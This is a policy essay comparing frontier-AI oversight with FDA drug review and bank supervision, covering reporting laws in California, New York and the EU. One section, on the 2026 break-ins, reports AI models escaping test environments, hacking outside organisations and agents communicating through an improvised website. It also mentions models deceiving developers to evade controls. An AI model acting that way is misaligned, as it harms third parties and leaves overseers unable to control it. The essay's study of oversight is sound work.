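Some letters revealed much less. The FDA had found problems at the factory that makes a Botox competitor for Galderma, but it redacted so much of the letter that Galderma's own announcement was more informative. The agency usually redacts more about manufacturing than about clinical trials, according to Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026).

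The FDA's policy on publishing complete response letters has been unstable. The agency stopped publishing new letters in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the practice, then released 14 in July, as Fierce Biotech reported. In October it listed the letters first in its plans for greater transparency. By 12 November it appeared to have paused publication again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). A company deciding what to tell the agency therefore can't be sure which parts of the agency's reply will become public.

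### Vioxx and Ranbaxy

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a large trial that ended the next year, patients taking it had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, which the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group. The FDA had the figures, including three heart attacks that were missing from the article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But the FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label warning until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo confirmed the danger.

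Until Congress gave it the power in 2007, the FDA could not order a new warning or further safety trials, so it could know about a risk and still have to negotiate with the company for years.

Merck also did not promptly give the FDA an important analysis of deaths among Vioxx patients, according to a 2008 article in *JAMA* by Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who used documents from lawsuits. In 2001 Merck's staff had combined two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss, and found significantly more deaths among those assigned to Vioxx than among those assigned to a placebo. Merck sent the FDA an analysis that left out deaths that occurred well after patients had stopped taking the drug, which made the difference look smaller. Access to raw data helps only if officials have time to look for analyses that a company has left out.

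Officials who check the calculations may still miss invented data. Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, had to show regulators that its tablets did not deteriorate in storage. A company normally does this by testing samples after three months, six months and so on. Ranbaxy tested some samples on the same day, or within a few days of each other, and reported the results as if the tests had been months apart. It also kept some samples in a refrigerator, where drugs usually deteriorate more slowly.

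Dinesh Thakur, who managed research information at the drugmaker Ranbaxy, discovered widespread fabrication when his boss asked him to check the company's filings in 2004. He resigned and contacted the FDA in 2005. FDA inspectors found serious problems at a Ranbaxy factory in 2006, and in 2008 the agency blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felonies in 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in fines and settlements.

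The FDA already had the right to inspect those factories. Thakur told it which products and records to examine. Even with his help, it took three years to block the imports and eight to obtain the guilty plea.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

The law firm Covington & Burling, acting for the unnamed company, filed the petition that led to the pause in April 2026. The firm argued that a rejection letter gives competitors a "roadmap" for avoiding the same mistakes without paying to discover them. *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, an essay in favour of publication, replies that this is the benefit of publishing the letters. If a competitor repeats a badly designed trial because it never heard of the first one, volunteers take risks for nothing. The firm also argued that the FDA's reasoning is inseparable from the company's confidential data. The essay concedes that this may be right in law,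 because the agency develops much of its policy by judging one application at a time.

Publication may also make companies less frank with officials. Eva Temkin, a lawyer who thinks the FDA's own rules forbid it from publishing letters about unapproved drugs, raised this concern in June 2026, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Bank supervisors use the same argument to defend the legal privilege for their examinations. The argument is less convincing for drugs than for banks, because a drug company that withholds data risks losing permission to sell.

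Another objection to publishing the letters is the staff needed to redact them. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, supported publication but decided against it, and later gave this as the reason, according to Josh Morrison's *An Incomplete Response* in Life Science Leader.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) leaves much of the redaction work to companies, which must justify each proposed redaction, but the agency makes the final decision, according to Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*. When the EMA refuses a drug, it usually publishes an explanation. In 2016 it also began publishing the detailed clinical reports that companies submit, though it does not publish the data on individual patients. It suspended most of this publication for several years around its move from London to Amsterdam. In 2020 the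 EU's highest court rejected a company's argument that the agency had to presume such reports confidential.

Companies have continued to seek European approval under these rules. Access to a large market evidently matters more to them than keeping the reports secret.

An AI regulator would have to be more careful than the EMA about what it publishes. The details of a failed drug trial rarely help anyone cause harm, but a full record of an AI model's hacking tests might contain usable attacks. The regulator could still publish its conclusions and criticisms. It could say that a company had given its model too little time to find software flaws, without describing any flaws the model found.

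### The "FDA for AI"

The White House briefly considered applying the drug model to AI. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which new models would be released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) linked the idea to concern about Mythos.

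Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that other officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played the remark down. David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, argued that the real problem was that Chinese and other models would soon have advanced hacking skills, so the government should strengthen its defences. Hassett then said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

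President Trump put off signing a broader order on 21 May and signed a lighter one on 2 June. The lighter order asks some companies to let the government review their models for 30 days before release, but doesn't require a licence (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The White House said "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026).

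### How far the drug model fits AI

Hassett's version would have left out internal models. A drug earns its maker almost nothing until the FDA allows its sale, so the agency can wait for the evidence. An AI company can profit from an unreleased model without anyone's permission by using it to write code and run experiments. Even where the law requires AI companies to file reports, officials usually have to rely on fines or orders rather than the power to refuse a sale.

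The investigational application is a better precedent for internal models than the final approval, because a company files it before it has anything to sell. A similar AI law could require a company to notify the government and wait a fixed period before first using a new model in-house. The law would have to define "new model" carefully, or a company could describe each model as an update of the last.

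The two industries also have different incentives to test well. A drug company that wants to prove its product works needs a large, careful trial, because a weak one will probably miss the effect and the FDA will reject the drug. An AI company that wants its model to look harmless benefits from a weak test, as does a drug company testing for side effects. Vioxx is therefore a better guide than relacorilant to what an AI regulator should expect.

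Drugs also change less than AI models. The tablet on sale should be the same as the one in the trials, and a manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before making major manufacturing changes. AI developers keep changing their models, which can make earlier test results out of date. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that use AI. Since 2022 the law has let device manufacturers submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them, and a change that follows an approved plan needs no new application. This works best when the manufacturer can predict what a change will do, which developers of frontier models often can't.

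Speed is another difficulty. A standard FDA review of a new drug takes about ten months after the agency accepts the application. Fable 5 had a successor within about half that time.

An AI regulator could adopt other parts of the system without requiring a licence or a long review. It could require companies to file a plan before each capability test, stating the exact model version, the time allowed and the result that would count as a warning. Afterwards, companies would submit a record of every attempt, much as drug companies submit data on every patient. Officials could then see whether the model had failed because the task was beyond it or because a tool had crashed. They could also compare the plans with the records to identify any test a company had not reported.

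## Reports and answers that AI companies must give

California, New York and the European Union require developers of frontier AI models to file reports, and can fine those that don't. No American or European authority has to approve a model before its developer uses or sells it, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell its product. The reporting laws differ most in what officials can do after receiving a report. California's office receives summaries and has little power to ask for more, while the European Commission can demand any information it needs to check that a developer is obeying the law.

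### California's reports on internal use

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models have the heaviest duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of the models, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

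A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

The duty is unusual because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. If a company used a model in-house for six months before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, it would file about two summaries under a quarterly schedule before the public heard of the model.

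The company chooses the tests, writes the assessment and summarises it. SB 53 does not give the office the power to demand the results behind a summary. If a company reports that its model poses no material risk of a serious cyberattack, officials can't tell whether the testers allowed the model 64,000 or 5 million tokens per attempt.

The law protects the summaries well. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack, a legal database. The office and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries on internal use. The office could therefore hold a warning about an unreleased model's hacking skills without clear permission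 to show it to the federal specialists who could test the model.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with names removed, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company it describes.

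The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or the catastrophic harm described above. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a company's servers without hurting anyone might not meet the definition.

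The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, hiding a capability saved a company $200 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out.

### New York's office in the financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments brought its definitions close to California's and set a start date of 1 January 2027, so companies do not yet have to file anything under it. Once it takes effect, companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

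The amended Act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee large frontier developers. This may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the department's staff already read confidential files and question the companies that wrote them. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. Neither agency has much experience testing AI models.

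### What the European Union can demand

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or its number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not ended.

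Most large developers have signed the Code of Practice, which offers one voluntary way to comply with the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the risks the company considered, its evaluation results, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For its most capable models, a company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

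The report must also include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the testing software crashed in 30% of attempts, five random samples would include a crash 83% of the time, but only 23% of the time if it crashed in 5% of attempts. Officials can detect a badly broken test from a few samples, but would need many more to find an occasional fault.

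Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request a company's technical documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. When documents are not enough, Article 92 allows officials to evaluate the model itself. Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to correct a failure, reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding.

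Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, which they must store securely and delete once it is no longer needed for that purpose. Deletion protects companies, but if a model turns out in 2028 to be more dangerous than its developer claimed in 2026, officials may no longer have the original claim to consult.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a company that refuses a request for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the fine for refusing at 1% or €7.5 million, but those figures appear in Article 99, which deals with misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

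A larger fine can deter a company even when it is less likely to be caught. Suppose that a company with a turnover of $50 billion would gain $200 million by hiding a capability. A fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, would deter the company if its chance of being caught exceeded about 13%. A fine of 1% would deter it only if the chance exceeded 40%.

| | California | New York | European Union |
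|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or by designation |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
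| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. The models had compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of July Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. By September Anthropic had added a fourth case and explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, when a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In September Google announced that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing login details, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are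 Enough*.

These incidents are evidence about capabilities as well as safety. A model that breaks into a real company is clearly capable of doing so, whereas a model may fail a hacking test only because the testers did a poor job.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but not of two other incidents involving its agents. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also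 had not reported a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised forum for talking to each other.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the EU AI Act's duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act's definition makes a narrow reading easy. It covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that a company stops before any damage occurs may not fit any of these, even if it reveals a lot about the model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

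### The first formal requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Some of the companies had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had ignored informal enquiries.

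The European Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitored its use after release. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described these questions in an interview with Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The answers about access could help officials decide how much weight to give the evaluators' results.

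Not every developer received these questions. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them for months. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request receives another and risks a fine if it still doesn't answer.

The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Inside IT reported in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

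The voluntary documents seem to have lacked information the Commission wanted. It asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. By late November it had also asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

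After RubyGems, an obvious question was how many incidents there had been. A company that volunteers documents can describe two incidents fully and truthfully and leave out a third. If it leaves one out when formally asked how many there were, its answer is incomplete and the Commission can fine it. Officials can also use a formal request to learn about incidents they have never heard of, if the company has found them.

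OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December, and a spokesperson said that the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to begin in December or January.

A formal investigation may take much longer than the life of a model. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining similar powers under the Digital Services Act, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases under that law produced a fine in the first year. The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

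### Does the AI Act cover a test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the investigations could fail over whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' models broke out during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply.

The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

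Article 2 also denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions". The Act's definition concerns planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. The Hugging Face incident was not such a trial, because nobody planned to test these models on other people's servers.

Much may depend on which models the companies were testing. The exemption applies only before a model reaches the market, so it offers little protection to a company that was testing a model it already sold. The company has a stronger case if the model was unreleased. Officials should therefore ask which exact version was involved in each incident and when, if ever, it went on sale.

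Article 91 lets the Commission request information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. If the Act does not apply to a model, a company can argue that the Commission has no right to information about it.

### Models that never reach the market

One of the EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

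How many internal models this excuses is debatable. Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal deployment includes models that generate training data for other models. If a company can't build the product it sells without that data, the internal model seems essential to it. But a model that only suggests ideas to researchers is harder to connect to any particular sale, though it may speed up the company's progress more.

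Kwon and Casper identify this uncertainty about scope as one of three gaps in American and European rules that let internal models escape oversight. Another is that compliance tends to be checked at a fixed moment, such as a model's release. A Model Report may accurately describe the version on sale but omit a stronger one that the company's engineers started using a week later. California's quarterly summaries partly close this gap.

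Companies that must report and answer questions still know more than the regulator. Before a model is released, there are no public complaints or press coverage to alert the regulator to a problem, so the regulator usually depends on the company for the first sign of one as well as for answers about it.

Charnock and colleagues discuss facts that companies could disclose to narrow this gap. One is how the company divides its computing power between internal and public models. A regulator that saw the internal share jump from 20% to 50% would have good reason to ask what the company was running. Another is how long models work without human supervision, which indicates how capable they are and how much damage they could do before anyone noticed. A description of the safeguards would help officials judge whether staff could stop a model that misbehaved. The paper also considers having companies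 name the family a model belongs to, which would let officials link an internal version to tests of a released one.

Because these facts could also help rivals or attackers, companies should file them confidentially, as they already do with California's summaries. A company could report all of them without handing over the model or its training methods.

### Models below the threshold

SB 53's duties to summarise internal risk and to report incidents apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer. For models below the threshold, the law only encourages developers to report incidents. A company could therefore have to report on one very large model but not on a smaller model that is better at hacking.

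The EU's lower threshold and its power to designate models make this less likely in Europe, though officials need to know something about a model before they can designate it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. It could propose that once a developer qualifies, its duties cover its most capable models regardless of training compute. Such a developer would then gain no legal advantage by keeping a model just under the compute threshold.

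### Incidents that companies find late

Every deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May, and the public learned of it from outsiders in September. A company with poor monitoring can meet a 72-hour deadline and still report an incident four months after it happened, and a company that doesn't monitor at all will have no incidents to report.

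Requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do on the internet and to search them regularly would be more useful than a shorter reporting deadline, which would not help companies discover incidents. When one incident is found, officials could also ask the company to search for similar ones. California already requires companies to report the date of each incident, so its office can compare that date with the date the report arrived. A long delay would be a reason to examine the company's monitoring.

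### Securities filings

American securities law requires some companies to disclose information that AI laws do not. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the statement contains a materially false claim, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, investors can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

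Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions that September, and that each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anyone can read such a filing, including a government with no power over the company.

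The figures don't contradict Anthropic's public estimate in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Engineers with an AI model can produce a lot of code they would not have bothered to write by hand, and research still has to wait for experiments and chips. So the filing is good evidence that staff depend heavily on the model, but weak evidence of how fast the company is advancing.

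An official can use the filing to ask precise questions, such as which model wrote the code, whether Anthropic had released that model, and how much of the code an engineer read before the company used it. An official in California could also compare the filing with the company's confidential summary for the same quarter and ask the company to explain any large difference.

Securities filings cover only what matters to investors. A model's ability to help design a pathogen might never appear in one, unless the company thought it could lead to lawsuits or restrictions. At a company as large as Alphabet, a fact about one AI model may be too small a part of the business to be material. A private company that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to file a registration statement.

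### Companies' objections

Some companies object to reporting the same thing to several governments. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly meets this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Once it does, a company that breaks the federal rule also breaks California's law. SB 53 also bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. A shared reporting form for California, New York and the EU would save companies more work without reducing what any government learns.

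Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act. According to Christoph, the Commission has told companies that stay outside the Code to expect more requests for information and more detailed ones.

Critics on the other side think the duties are too weak. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The dispute over RubyGems supports them, because the Commission had conflicting accounts from OpenAI and the researchers, and the company's documents alone could not establish which was right.

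Virkkunen is sceptical of companies' warnings as well as their reassurances. She told reporters that talk of AI wiping out humanity might be partly marketing, and that companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous. This is sensible advice about products, but it could discourage companies from reporting frankly on models they have not decided to sell.

Companies may also fear that honest reports will be used to punish them. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident and now faces a possible investigation over it. If the Commission fines a company for an incident it reported promptly, others will interpret the duty to report as narrowly as they can. But a company could neglect its security and avoid a fine by reporting the incidents that result if the Commission never penalises reported incidents. The Commission could reserve the largest fines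 for incidents that companies concealed. Article 101 leaves room for this because it requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of an offence when setting a fine.

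## Examiners on the premises: what bank supervision shows

An official who reads a company's reports learns only what the company looked for and wrote down. Bank supervisors address this by sending examiners into the banks, and each of the largest banks is assigned a team that examines it all year. American officials have examined national banks since the 1860s, and economists have measured some of the results. Examiners find losses that banks had kept out of their accounts, but they have also found serious problems and failed to make the bank fix them.

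### How supervisors examine a large bank

Several American agencies share the work of supervising banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, oversees the companies that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency oversees national banks. State supervisors oversee state-chartered banks together with either the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

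Some examiners have desks inside the largest banks. They read the risk reports that managers write for one another, meet traders and risk staff, and can follow up an odd answer the same afternoon. A filed report gives the bank's conclusion, but an examiner on site may also learn that the head of risk argued against it, or that the bank is about to sell a product it has not yet described to any regulator.

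Banks also file a standard quarterly report on their assets, income and overdue loans, and the largest banks add confidential data on individual loans. Because every bank uses the same definitions, a supervisor can notice that two banks have graded the same borrower differently. Brazil's central bank uses software to help supervisors act on such data. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* that when supervisors did act, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak firms.

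Examiners check the data by reading the files for a sample of loans. Each file holds the borrower's accounts, the valuation of any property and the record of payments, so the examiner can judge independently whether the bank will get its money back. If a bank has wrongly described 2% of its loans as sound, a random sample of 150 files has a 95% chance of including at least one of those loans. A sample of five, as in the EU's Code of Practice, has a chance of about 10%.

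Examiners sum up their findings in a rating called CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. They score each part, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. Management is the hardest part to score from filed reports alone. A profitable bank can still score badly on it because its managers can't explain what they would do if interest rates rose sharply.

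Supervisors sometimes ask several banks the same question at once, such as how each values loans on office buildings, in what they call a horizontal review. It can reveal that a practice which looked reasonable at one bank is much laxer than its rivals'. The bank could not have reported this because it can't see its rivals' files. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has promised to re-examine how the Fed uses these reviews, according to National Mortgage News' *Bowman's reform agenda targets ratings, supervision, capital*.

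### Stress tests on the regulator's own models

Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how each large bank would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and securities, but the Fed estimates the losses with its own models (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). The Fed applies the same assumptions to every bank, whereas a bank that forecast its own losses could choose optimistic ones.

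The result affects how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and supervisors measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9% in the imagined recession, and its planned dividends for a year come to 0.5%. Its stress capital buffer is the sum of the 3-point fall and the dividends, so the bank must hold 3.5% on top of the basic minimum of 4.5%.

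The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that in the 2026 stress test the banks together lost more than $708 billion and their capital fell by 1.6 points. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020, but that it changed no bank's capital requirement. The Fed had frozen the buffers while it considered changes to the test.

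### The rules that let banks speak frankly

What examiners learn and write about a bank is confidential supervisory information. Under the Fed's rules, an examination report is government property even when the bank holds a copy, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts such reports from public requests. The bank may not publish its rating, even a good one. If it could, banks with good ratings would publish them and depositors would assume the worst about the rest, which is the unravelling that Grossman described. Some of those depositors would then withdraw their money, and a bank that might have recovered could fail.

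Courts also recognise a bank examination privilege, which lets an agency withhold its examiners' opinions and recommendations in a lawsuit so that examiners and banks can be frank with each other. The privilege doesn't cover facts, and a judge can override it if a litigant needs the material enough.

A separate law protects the bank's privileged legal documents. Suppose a bank's lawyers investigate its traders and write a memo about what went wrong. The memo is privileged, so customers who sue the bank can't obtain it. A company that shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses that protection, and most federal appeals courts have refused to make an exception for documents shown to the government. Congress made one for banks in 2006. Under 12 USC 1828(x), a bank that gives a privileged document to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else, so the supervisor can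 read and use the memo but the customers still can't obtain it.

AI companies generally lack this protection. If one of them gave an AI regulator its lawyers' account of how a model broke into another firm's servers, that firm might be able to obtain the account and use it in court. The 2006 law protects "any person" who submits information to a state bank supervisor, so an AI company could try to claim that protection when dealing with New York's AI office, which is part of the state's bank regulator. But Congress wrote the law with banks in mind, and a careful company would want one that explicitly covered AI.

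Bank secrecy also hides supervisors' mistakes. The public could not read the Fed's warnings to Silicon Valley Bank until the bank had failed. The Fed then published more than two dozen confidential documents with its review, according to CCUL, a credit union association.

### What economists have measured

The best evidence that inspections uncover hidden facts comes from Italy. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019) studied surprise inspections of banks chosen almost at random, which let them compare inspected banks with similar ones that were not inspected. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning that the borrower had stopped paying or probably would not repay in full.

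An inspection is unlikely to make a borrower stop paying, so many of these loans were probably already bad. Banks had an incentive to keep lending to struggling firms so that the firms could keep repaying their old loans. The inspected banks lent less for a while afterwards and shifted credit towards healthier firms. The study can't show how many bad loans the inspectors missed. Some reclassified loans may also have been borderline cases that the inspectors judged too strictly.

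Examiners' findings soon go out of date. In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (2000), Berger, Davies and Flannery compared confidential government ratings of large American bank companies with share prices and bond market indicators from 1989 to 1992. The government ratings were generally worse than the market measures at predicting how a bank would perform, unless they came from a recent on-site inspection. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other.

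This doesn't prove that markets can replace examiners. Shareholders care about future profits, while supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank might fail, so the two groups were not trying to predict quite the same thing. Share prices also reflect information that supervisors require companies to disclose. An internal AI model has no market price.

The result of an examination also depends on who carries it out. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule the banks can't influence. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings the two sets of examiners gave the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010, which were examined every 12 or 18 months.

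Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans when federal examiners were in charge, so strict examiners affected the figures banks filed as well as their ratings. A bank is unlikely to deteriorate every time federal examiners arrive, so the difference must come mainly from the examiners.

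The rotation alone can't show whose ratings were right. But Agarwal and colleagues found that more banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, which suggests the leniency did harm. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained some of the gap.

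A government could copy the rotation by having two teams examine the same AI company in turn. If their conclusions differed as much as the bank ratings did, officials would know that a reassuring report from either team deserved less trust.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. California's bank regulator closed it on 10 March.

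The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. A finding is a written notice of a problem that the bank has to fix. The Fed began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its first review that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they found. The second failure seems to have mattered more, because anyone could have found the central fact without an inspection. The notes to the bank's published accounts showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as the shareholders' stake in the bank.

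Officials still dispute why supervisors did not act. The 2023 review blamed the looser rules that followed a 2018 law and a less assertive style of supervision under Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision until October 2021. The Fed's inspector general also criticised the looser rules, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee.

Bowman then hired the consulting firm Starling to look again. Liezel Once's *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026) reports its first conclusions, which Bowman announced in September 2026. Supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the weaknesses by March 2022. They believed doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Bowman also said that the looser rules had not caused the delays and that Quarles was not to blame.

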